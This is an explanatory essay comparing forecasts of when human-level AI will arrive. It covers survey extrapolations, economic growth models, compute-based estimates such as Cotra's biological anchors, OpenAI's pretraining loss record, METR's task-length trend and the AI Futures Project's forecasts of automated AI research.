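Hanson kept collecting answers until 2017, and they varied widely between subfields. Melanie Mitchell put analogical reasoning at 5%, Wendy Hall put computer-assisted training at less than 1%, and Claire Cardie put language processing at 20%. Boi Faltings said that in his field, solving constraint problems, machines had passed human level twenty years earlier. Hanson wanted people to judge each field as its researchers had conceived it at the start of the period, because anyone looking back can pick out the areas that happened to do well.

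AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* applies the same arithmetic to Hanson's answers and to a larger survey from 2016:

| Who answered | Median wait for human-level AI, from 2020 |
|---|---|
| Hanson's contacts (about 15) | 372 years |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years in the subfield (8) | 142 years |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years (38) | 86 years |
| 2016 survey, under 10 years (69) | 24 years |
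| 2016 survey, everyone (107) | 36 years |

The same method gives both a forecast of decades and one of almost four centuries, depending mostly on how long the respondents had worked in the field. Veterans may rate the same progress as smaller than newcomers do. But if most of the progress was recent, veterans were also averaging it over many slow years that newcomers had never seen. This fits the 2016 survey, in which 67% of respondents said that progress in their area was speeding up.

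Dividing the remaining distance by the average speed only works if the speed stays the same. Suppose a field covers 5% of the distance to human level in its first twenty years, and its pace doubles every decade. It covers about 1.7% in the first decade, 3.3% in the second, and then 6.7%, 13.3%, 26.7% and 53.3% in the next four, so it reaches human level just before the end of the sixth decade. The correct forecast after twenty years is therefore about forty more years, while dividing the remaining distance by the average speed so far gives 380.

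Assuming that "current rates of progress" can continue for centuries has a further problem, because those rates depended on computing getting rapidly cheaper. By Davidson's figures, the price of computation fell by eleven orders of magnitude between 1956 and 2020. If it kept falling at that pace for another 372 years, it would drop by about 64 more orders of magnitude, and a single training run could use vastly more computation than he reports for all the animal nervous systems in the history of evolution. Evolution produced human intelligence with less, so it would be strange if AI researchers needed that much. A defender of the long estimate could reply that AI research lacks ideas rather than computing power. That is possible, but then the fraction of the distance covered while computing power grew rapidly is a poor guide to how fast the ideas will come.

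### Forecasts of centuries or millennia

In a 2008 blog post, *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson took a still longer view. He had just read Kurzweil's book and was not convinced that the singularity would come before 2045, "or even 2300". If forced to guess, he wrote, he would expect human-level AI to take "a slog of many more centuries or millennia", though he allowed for surprises along the way.

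Aaronson had worked on AI as a student and thought the field was making exciting progress. But he saw nothing in the history of science to suggest that a field must either be failing or be on course to reach its ultimate goal within our lifetimes. He compared human-level AI to the great problems of mathematics, where people learn to look for an easier question they would have to answer first. Mathematicians eventually solved some of those problems, such as Fermat's Last Theorem, but even the best of them could not say beforehand how far away the solution was.

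That last point could equally be used against Aaronson, because if nobody can see how far away the summit is, he can't know that it is centuries away. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, made this objection in the comments, arguing that Aaronson was mistaking his ignorance of how to build AI for knowledge that it was distant. Yudkowsky said that heavier-than-air flight and atomic energy each "still looked fifty years off or impossible" five years before they arrived. A commenter on Hanson's reply, *Aaronson on Singularity*, complained that Aaronson had given no justification for his timeframe. Aaronson did give reasons, but they are better reasons for great uncertainty than for a late date.

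Chalmers's 2010 paper also discussed what would follow if superintelligence came "within centuries", as Hanson noted in *When Is "Soon"?*, but Chalmers was not predicting that AI would take that long. He doubted forecasts based on faster hardware because he thought the algorithms were the hard part, and he wanted an argument that would still hold if progress was slow. He argued that since evolution had produced intelligence without foresight, people should be able to produce it too, given enough time. He estimated a better-than-even chance of human-level AI before 2100, which implies a median less than ninety years after the paper.

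### Economic growth, which gives earlier dates

People who extrapolate from the history of the world economy, however, often get a date for the singularity in this century. For most of the past, output took many lifetimes to double, but it doubled between 2000 and 2019. If growth has sped up so much before, it could do so again.

In *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (1998), Hanson explained the pattern as a series of three separate stages, hunting, farming and industry, which he fitted to two million years of estimated world output. Within each stage, the economy doubled at a fairly steady rate. Output increased by a factor of a few hundred in each stage and grew about a hundred times faster than in the one before.

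A factor of a few hundred is eight or nine doublings. The industrial economy doubled about every 15 years, and Hanson estimated in 1998 that it had been doing so for about a century. If the pattern held, the next stage was a few decades away. In a message that June, *Long-Run Growth Trends*, he wrote that the change might come within "the next 50 years or so". The paper says that history "weakly suggests" a new stage within a century, with output doubling in days.

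He also had another model, in which growth is slow while people's impatience limits investment and fast once only the world's wealth limits it. *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, an essay also dated June 1998, used this model to put the change "roughly another century and a half" away. So in the same month, from more or less the same history, he forecast both fifty years and a hundred and fifty. It is hard to say which model is better, because there are only two earlier transitions to learn from, farming and industry.

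David Roodman sees economic growth as one continuous acceleration, whereas Hanson divides it into stages. Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) fits estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE with a model in which a larger economy tends to grow at a faster percentage rate. He illustrates the mechanism with an imaginary economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. In the first generation, all four inputs double. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to four. The economy can now invest four times as much, so in the next generation each input grows from two units to six. Output rises ninefold, to 36, compared with fourfold in the first generation, so growth is getting faster.

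Such a process reaches infinity at a definite date when projected forward, much as infinitely many doublings fit into four years in Chalmers's example. Roodman added random shocks to the model, partly in the hope of making infinity merely possible, but it remained almost certain, with a median date of 2047 and a 95% range of 16 years either way. He does not believe that output will become infinite, but he takes the result as a sign that the world economy is unstable and could explode or collapse. He thinks AI is the most plausible cause of an explosion. His updated paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2026), still gives a median of 2047.

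The narrow range around 2047 covers only uncertainty within the model, and the model fits the last two centuries poorly. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was far higher than the model would have predicted from earlier data, and growth since 1990 has been slower than it predicts. Roodman recalls a similar projection from 1960, in which Heinz von Foerster and colleagues extended the curve of world population and found that it became infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. They probably meant it as a joke. The population growth rate peaked in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

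The slowdown in population growth also weakens the case for Roodman's date, as Davidson explains in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*. New ideas get harder to find, so it takes a growing number of people just to keep growth steady. Growth could accelerate as long as more output led to more people, and more people to more ideas. But in most of the world, higher incomes now go with smaller families, and growth has not sped up since about 1880.

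AI that could do the work of researchers might restore this loop, because a richer economy could build more of that AI. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* notes that standard growth models typically predict explosive growth once capital can replace labour very effectively. The record of past output makes an economic explosion later this century more plausible, but it contains no information about when such AI will exist, so it gives little reason to prefer 2047 to 2100.

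### What direct evidence about AI adds

Davidson's isolated forecaster has never heard of a chess program or a chatbot, and Davidson doesn't dispute that this omission matters. He offers his result as a starting point for people to adjust, and says they should rely on it less the more they trust other evidence. For example, if Apple had already announced the release date of the next iPhone, nobody would use base rates to guess it.

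In 2021 he thought that such evidence made AGI in the next few years less likely, because the best systems were nowhere near it. Assuming AGI would not arrive by 2025, his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 fell from 8% to 4.6%. By late 2026, after AI's successes in mathematics, such evidence made AGI in the next few years more likely.

How far the progress of recent years should move the forecast depends on how much more likely that progress is if AGI is close. The 7.5% chance of AGI within thirty years is equivalent to odds of about 1 to 12. Raising it to 50% requires recent progress to be about twelve times as likely if AGI comes within thirty years as if it takes longer. With a starting chance of 1 in 100 per year, a ratio of less than six is enough.

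| How many times likelier the evidence is if AGI comes within 30 years | Starting from 7.5% | Starting from 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20% | 35% |
| 6 | 33% | 52% |
| 12 | 49% | 68% |

These ratios are not extreme. Someone who thinks that AI able to do original mathematics would be rare in a world still many decades from AGI could easily accept a ratio of twelve, which would give roughly a thirty-year forecast even starting from the historical record. A sceptic might answer that computers can check proofs, so AI was always likely to succeed in mathematics long before it succeeded in work with no clear right answer. That could justify a ratio of three, which leaves the median well beyond thirty years. Progress in mathematics and progress in programming are also not independent pieces of evidence if the same training methods produced both.

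Direct evidence also has weaknesses. In 2016, Muehlhauser described a forecasting method in which people list the abilities that AI still lacks, such as long-term memory or planning, and estimate the shortest time it could take to add them. He had never seen anyone base such estimates on much more than gut feeling. His own 70% range for AI able to do most human jobs ran from about 10 to 120 years, and he called even that range unstable.

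The historical record is most useful when nobody can measure how much work remains. When people can measure it and progress is steady, Davidson recommends extrapolating the rate of progress instead. His example is the number of transistors on a chip, which grew so regularly for decades that engineers could predict when it would pass a given level.

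## Forecasts from computing power, and why they often gave twenty or thirty years

Computing power is one of the few measurable inputs to AI, and its price has fallen fairly steadily for decades. Since the 1980s, forecasters have used that trend to predict when human-level AI will arrive. They estimate how much computation it would take to match a human brain, or to train a system that matches one, and then work out when someone will be able to afford it.

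The calculation needs two numbers. One is the gap between what human-level AI requires and what people can afford now, counted in orders of magnitude. The other is the time it takes to gain one order of magnitude:

years to wait = missing orders of magnitude × years needed to gain one

Suppose AI needs a trillion times more computation than anyone can buy today, which is twelve tenfold gains. Each tenfold gain takes about 3.3 doublings. If computation doubles every two years, each gain takes about 6.6 years and all twelve take about 80. If computation quadruples every year, each gain takes about 1.7 years and all twelve take about 20.

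| Growth in affordable computation | Years per order of magnitude | Wait for twelve orders |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every two years | 6.6 | 80 years |
| Doubles every 18 months | 5.0 | 60 years |
| Doubles every year | 3.3 | 40 years |
| Quadruples every year | 1.7 | 20 years |

Two people can therefore agree on how much computing power AI requires and still forecast it nearly a century away or two decades away, depending on the growth rate they assume. Faster growth also means that a mistake about the requirement shifts the forecast by fewer years. Someone who underestimates the requirement by a factor of 100 will be wrong by 13 years at the slowest rate in the table, but by only about three at the fastest.

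### Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil

The roboticist Hans Moravec made one of the first careful forecasts of this kind in *Mind Children* (1988). He estimated the brain's computing power at about 10 trillion operations a second, and predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would match it before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030.

Moravec explained a revised estimate in *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998). He reasoned that the retina processes about ten images a second, each with a million points, to detect edges and movement. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to do this for each point, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes 100 trillion instructions a second. Moravec expected cheap machines with that much power in the 2020s. Going from the retina's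 speed to the brain's, a factor of 100,000, takes 25 years if computers double in speed every 18 months.

Moravec's estimate assumes that the rest of the brain works about as efficiently as the retina, and his date assumes that the software will be ready when the hardware is. He defended the second assumption by arguing that AI programs had tended to improve whenever researchers got faster machines.

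Vinge also relied largely on the hardware trend when he forecast in 1993 that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive within thirty years. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He named specific years because, as the writer Charles Platt had pointed out, AI enthusiasts had been making similar promises for the previous thirty years. If neurons were as powerful as Vinge feared, and the computers of 1993 were ten orders of magnitude short of the brain, computers that doubled in power every 18 months would have needed about fifty years to catch up.

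Kurzweil predicted in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) that machines would reach human level by 2029, thirty years later. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he kept that date and put the singularity in 2045. He estimated that 10^16 calculations a second, a hundred times Moravec's 1998 figure, would be enough to reproduce what the brain does, and that $1,000 would buy this much computing power around 2020. He expected the software to take somewhat longer, but predicted that a machine would be able to pass for a person in conversation by 2029.

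Kurzweil got 2045 by extending the curve. He calculated that by the mid-2040s $1,000 would buy 10^26 calculations a second, about as much as all human brains together, and that a year's spending of $1 trillion would buy a billion times that. His date depends partly on the threshold he chose. He expected the computing power added each year to equal that of all human brains by the early 2030s, but he did not count this as the singularity because it would not yet expand human intelligence profoundly enough.

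People working in this period naturally arrived at forecasts of twenty or thirty years. Most of them saw a gap of five to eight orders of magnitude, and computers were gaining one order of magnitude every three to five years. Multiplying the two gives 15 to 40 years.

### Cotra's model of training

Moravec and Kurzweil estimated the power needed to run a mind. Modern AI systems also have to be trained, which takes far more computation. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. A computer with the power Kurzweil thought sufficient for a brain would have needed more than sixty years to complete that training.

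In *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system with the algorithms of 2020. She took a low and a high figure from biology. The low figure was 10^24 operations, which is what a brain performs in a billion seconds, or about 32 years, at 10^15 operations a second. The high figure was about 10^41, her estimate of the computation performed by all the nervous systems in evolutionary history.

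She gave most weight to estimates between these extremes, based on training a neural network of roughly the brain's power. The computation this takes depends heavily on how long the system must act before it gets feedback on how well it did. A system predicting the next word gets feedback at once, but one running a company might not get any for months, so each lesson takes far more computation.

Cotra then projected three trends:

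- better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three years
- the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years
- spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025, then double every two years until it hit 1% of US GDP.

Together these produce a tenfold gain about every 2.6 years while spending is rising quickly, and about every four years once spending can grow only as fast as the economy. Her central estimate was a median of about 2050, thirty years away. The same model gave 2040, twenty years away, under more aggressive assumptions and 2090, seventy years away, under more conservative ones.

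In 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030. She had come to think that a narrower system might be enough if it could automate AI research, and that training with quick feedback might suffice to build it. Deep learning had also kept improving with scale for two more years without hitting an obvious obstacle. By late 2026, she had argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) that a naive extrapolation would imply superintelligence within a year if AI's acceleration of AI research compounds.

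Yudkowsky rejected the whole method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He pointed out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast AGI for the year when computers could draw 20 watts. A machine that thinks differently from a brain may also use a completely different amount of computation. This is a good reason to distrust any single estimate of the computation required, and Cotra largely allowed for it by using a range of seventeen orders of magnitude. A range that wide can still inform a forecast if computation is growing fast enough to cross most of it in a few decades.

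### How fast computation is growing, and what could slow it

The computation used to train leading models has grown much faster than Cotra assumed. Epoch AI estimates that it rose by four to five times a year between 2010 and 2024. Algorithms have also become more efficient. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, which is nearly a threefold gain each year.

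Other measurements give a slower rate. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the published methods and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computation needed by a factor of 12, and better models cut it by 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they cut it by a factor of about 44 in six years, or 1.9 a year.

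The size of the experiment may explain some of the difference, because many improvements help large training runs more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a technique saves about 10% on a small run but makes a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. Patel and Han also think better model designs were valuable mainly because they made very large runs possible. If so, algorithms would improve more slowly once companies stopped building larger computers.

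Companies will have to slow down at some point, because much of the growth in computing power has come from spending. Cottier and colleagues (2024) found in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year and would pass $1 billion by 2027. At that pace, a run would cost $100 billion in 2032 and as much as the United States now produces in a year by about 2039.

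Power and chips may become scarce before money does. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI concluded that by 2030 companies could probably do training runs of about 2 × 10^29 operations, roughly 10,000 times what GPT-4 needed. The tightest limits were electricity and the capacity of chip factories. A single site was likely to get between one and five gigawatts. Another 10,000-fold increase after that would need a much larger share of the world's industry.

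Growth in total training computation has already been uneven. OpenAI used less of it for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it had found that it could gain more from the later stages of training. Before GPT-6 appeared, Epoch AI argued that this drop was temporary. Companies could expand the later stages very quickly while those stages used a small share of the computation, but once they used most of it, tripling them would roughly triple the total.

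If computing power must still grow by twelve orders of magnitude, the forecast depends heavily on which trends continue. The table assumes that chips give 35% more computation per dollar each year, roughly the recent trend.

| What continues | Growth per year | Wait for twelve orders |
|---|---|---|
| Total computation at 4.5 times a year, algorithms at 3 times | 13.5 times | 11 years |
| Cheaper chips, with algorithms at 3 times a year | 4 times | 20 years |
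| Cheaper chips, with algorithms at 1.9 times a year | 2.6 times | 29 years |
| Cheaper chips only | 1.35 times | 92 years |

A forecaster who expects spending to level off in the early 2030s should therefore expect the computing power used for AI to grow by many orders of magnitude before then and by far fewer in each decade afterwards. The yearly chance of reaching human-level AI would rise during the spending boom and then fall, as it does in Kokotajlo's forecast.

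The supply of text could also run short. Patel and Han point out that people are not producing another internet's worth of text, so if better data has driven most progress, developers may depend on AI-written text. Neither has tested how well this works, and they say they have no particular reason to expect it to fail.

### Does more computation produce intelligence?

All these forecasts assume that once enough computation is available, someone will know how to use it. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves disputed this in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). They argued that human-level AI needs software as well as faster hardware, and that writing the software would first require a detailed scientific understanding of human thought.

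Allen and Greaves saw no reason for that understanding to grow exponentially. In their experience, the more deeply scientists study a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. They called this the "complexity brake". They thought AI programs had stayed brittle for the same reason, doing well at one narrow task and failing just outside it. They wrote that people would still be wondering at the end of the century whether the singularity was near.

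Kurzweil answered in *Don't Underestimate the Singularity* (2011) that software was improving too. One standard planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors made the calculation about 1,000 times faster, and better algorithms made it a further 43,000 times faster, approximately.

He also thought Allen had exaggerated how much there was to understand. The human genome comes to about 50 million bytes once its repetitions are removed, so the design of the brain cannot contain more information than that. The trillions of connections in an adult brain come from repeating a few patterns and then learning from experience. An engineer would need to understand the patterns and how the learning works, and the machine could learn the rest.

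The success of large trained networks has weakened the central step of Allen's argument. AI has proved famous conjectures without anyone first working out a theory of human thought. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes the many techniques of modern AI as mostly ways to harness "a much simpler and less interpretable process", in which a network learns to predict a vast body of data. Researchers still understand rather little about how these systems think. Allen and Greaves were right that understanding would come slowly, but much of the progress they thought this would block did not require it.

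Progress does get harder in some fields. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, calculated that keeping up the historical pace of improvement in computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The trend Kurzweil relied on looked smooth because the industry kept adding researchers. If their number stopped growing and AI did not make up the difference, the trend would probably slow.

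Kurzweil was more accurate about learning than about how researchers would make progress. He expected them to get many of the key principles by studying the brain in ever finer detail, but they mostly got results by training larger networks on more text. His estimate of the computation needed to run a brain also gave little guidance on how much a network would need for learning.

### OpenAI's pretraining record

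In November 2026 OpenAI published measurements that show more directly how much its computers, data and algorithms had improved its models. The measurements cover pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of a text. The "loss" measures how badly the model predicts new text. It is also called log-perplexity, because raising *e* to the power of the loss gives the perplexity. A loss of 0.91 gives a perplexity of about 2.5, which means that predicting the next piece is, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 2.5 equally likely options.

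*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives losses for 13 models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, including about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities to appear at losses between 0.70 and 0.68.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the record for the evaluator METR. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times faster. Other ways of fitting the trend show it falling four to ten times faster, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

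The fall in loss should normally slow down. Under the scaling laws that Jared Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, ten times as much computation cuts the loss by about 11%, so each further tenfold increase removes a little less than the one before. A sudden acceleration means that OpenAI increased its computation unusually fast, found much better methods or data, or had been doing badly until then.

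In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw argues that OpenAI had been doing badly, failing to scale up pretraining for two years and then applying two years of ordinary research all at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 in much the same way. Consistent with this account, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, notes little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Zvi, who writes the blog, nonetheless takes the data as further evidence that progress is accelerating.

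Reducing the loss from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the rate before February 2026, but less than five months at the rate since. If the recent fall was mostly catching up, the average over the whole period is a better guide. The loss fell from 0.99 to 0.76 in roughly four years, and at that pace it would reach 0.70 in about another year.

Data from Anthropic gives the catching-up explanation some support. Kaplan, now the company's chief science officer, published its loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Techkoll reports that, by METR's reading, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly, partly because it had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was fairly flat. The two companies' loss levels are not directly comparable because they used different test data. OpenAI's series is also open to doubt because the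 sample of code is small, the company changed how its models divide text into pieces, and Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement.

Loss also doesn't reflect the effects of training after pretraining, when models learn by trial and error on problems such as mathematics and programming. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their scores on an index of general capability as 127 and 149. Such broad indexes show no sudden change in early 2026. Techkoll reports that researchers at METR suggest models have also been getting better at using long written reasoning, which can raise their scores while the loss barely changes.

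In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much models that anyone can download improve without a reduction in loss. With loss held constant, capability still improved about half as fast as it did for the best such models overall, with a range of 35% to 75%. If that applies to the leading companies, a complete halt in pretraining gains would roughly halve the pace of progress, and a forecaster who looked only at loss would miss the progress that continued.

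The larger difficulty in using the formula to forecast a date is that the forecaster must know how far the loss has to fall, as well as how fast it will fall. Yudkowsky remarked, in a post that Zvi quotes, that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI can name the loss at which its models began to do important mathematics because that has already happened, but nobody has shown what loss, if any, corresponds to human-level AI.

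## Forecasts from AI speeding up AI research

OpenAI's loss record shows how fast its models improved, but not why. One possible reason is that AI has begun to do part of the research that improves AI, and many of the near-term forecasts of late 2026 depend on this. Better AI would then speed up research and produce still better AI sooner, as in Good's argument. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study, notes that some economic models predict years of progress compressed into months.

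### How the feedback loop works

Better AI makes research faster, but the easy improvements come first, so each new one takes more work. Which effect is stronger depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Software efficiency is how much AI work a given set of chips can do.

Suppose AI does all the research and nobody adds any hardware. When software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research goes twice as fast. But total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) for each doubling of efficiency, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. Dividing the extra work by the extra speed gives the time:

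time for one doubling = 2^(1/r − 1) × time for the previous doubling

If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last and progress accelerates explosively. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer and progress slows down, even though AI is doing all the work. In the table, the first doubling takes six months, and ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient.

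| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.82 times as long | 1 month | 2.4 years |
| 1.0 | the same | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 7 years | 27 years |
| 0.6 | 1.59 times as long | 32 years | 86 years |

People who agree that AI will soon automate AI research can still disagree about whether superintelligence will take two years or most of a century to follow.

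Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* (2024) put it at about 1.4 for image recognition and about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. Davidson and Tom Houlden's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025) used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. Starting from the same six months, ten doublings would take about 15 months at the top of that range, three years at the median and 9,000 years at the bottom. The actual time would be shorter than 9,000 years because companies would keep buying chips in the meantime.

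The estimates vary so much partly because it is hard to say whose research to count. In Davidson's older figures for image recognition, efficiency doubled about five and a half times while all AI research doubled once, which would make r about 5.5. If research on image recognition alone doubled four times over the same period, r was about 1.4.

Past researchers also kept getting more computers for their experiments, which the fixed-hardware case rules out. If labour and experiments matter equally, twice as many AI researchers sharing the same chips get only about 1.4 times as much done. With r at 1.4, each doubling then takes 16% longer than the last, and ten doublings take about 11 years instead of 2.4. So even a correct historical estimate of r can give far too early a date if experiments are the bottleneck.

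### Task length

This feedback loop requires AI that can do the research, so forecasters also need to measure how close AI is to that point. The best-known measure is task length, which METR calls the "time horizon". METR times people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software. It then has AI models try the same tasks, fits a curve to show how each model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A task length of eight hours refers to work that takes a skilled person eight hours, though the model may finish it in minutes.

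The length of the tasks AI can finish, measured by how long they take a person, has grown exponentially, and the growth has sped up. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) gave a doubling time of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In November 2026 METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months.

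Going from a week of work to a year of work takes between five and six doublings. That is about 20 months at 3.6 months per doubling, or a little over three years at the historical 210 days.

The doubling time seems to be the more reliable of the two numbers. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowing for error in the human times, some of which are guesses because nobody finished the task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The task lengths could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at the current pace that error would shift a forecast by only about four months. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR's harder tasks went to stronger people, a possible bias that remains untested.

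A more serious doubt is whether the tasks resemble research. METR's update added some that call for judgment, and the models did badly on them. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Training by trial and error is much harder when success is vaguely defined or takes months to appear, as with choosing a research direction.

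The companies' internal data gives much shorter task lengths. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections of METR's measure with OpenAI's and Google's figures on how well AI does the companies' own work. For the same models, the projected length at an 80% success rate was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. For the best models at the start of September 2026, the projection was 26.7 hours, while the companies' figures come to about 12 and 9 minutes.

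Some of that gap could come from requests that nobody could have fulfilled, which lower the success rate at every length. Even if the whole gap is real, a factor of 33 is only about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's current pace. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal figure grew far more slowly than the projections did between June and October, which matters more for dates. If that continues, the gap will widen, and a forecast based on METR's tasks could be wrong by much more than 18 months.

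### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, has built the most detailed model for turning such data into dates. The first milestone it forecasts is an Automated Coder, which an AI company would rather keep than its human software engineers. Next is a superhuman AI researcher, which the company would rather keep than a team of the best human researchers working without AI, followed by top-expert-dominating AI.

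The original version starts with the length of task that an Automated Coder would need to handle, then estimates how much "effective compute" a model would need to reach that length. Effective compute is the computation used in training multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. The simulation then runs forward, with AI contributing more to research as it improves, until AI reaches each milestone.

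Nobody knows what task length an Automated Coder needs, or whether any length would be enough. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) therefore added a method based on "uplift", meaning how many times faster AI makes programmers. The simplest version uses three numbers, which Kokotajlo estimated as an uplift of 2 at the time, an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder, and five months for the gain (the uplift minus 1) to double. The gain has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the forecast is May 2028.

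The forecast date depends more on the doubling time than on the starting uplift. If the uplift in August 2026 was 1.2, the top of the 1.04 to 1.2 range that METR had measured in an earlier experiment, the same calculation gives a date in spring 2029. If the doubling time is ten months instead of five, and Kokotajlo's other numbers are unchanged, it gives early 2030.

*AI 2027*, the scenario the group published in April 2025, has AI going from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. The group pushed its dates back by several years in December 2025, when it introduced the AI Futures Model, and has since moved them earlier. It pushed them back mainly because the new model estimated a smaller research speedup from AI that could not yet do all the coding.

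| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The November row is the more striking because it gives a date for a harder milestone than the rows above it.

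AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the April revision. New models had kept to the faster trend in task length, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed him enough that he lowered the task length he thought an Automated Coder needed, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one. This second change is a judgment about what the measure means, which no measurement could settle. With a doubling time of four months, it alone brings the date about six months closer.

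The forecasts are very uncertain, which the medians alone don't show. In August, Lifland still gave a 10% chance that an Automated Coder would come after October 2070. All the August dates also assume that companies go as fast as they technically can.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable quantities was about 65% as fast as in the *AI 2027* scenario. At that pace, the jump from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. They later raised their estimate of the pace to about 75%.

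### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A study of one company moved the forecasts in November. From mid-August to late October 2026, a METR team worked inside Anthropic, with a combined effort of about two and a half full-time employees. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computation, staffing and the use of AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3.

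Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports an estimate that Anthropic's model scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The scores come from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models are. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding recent internal models, which the public has never used, raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

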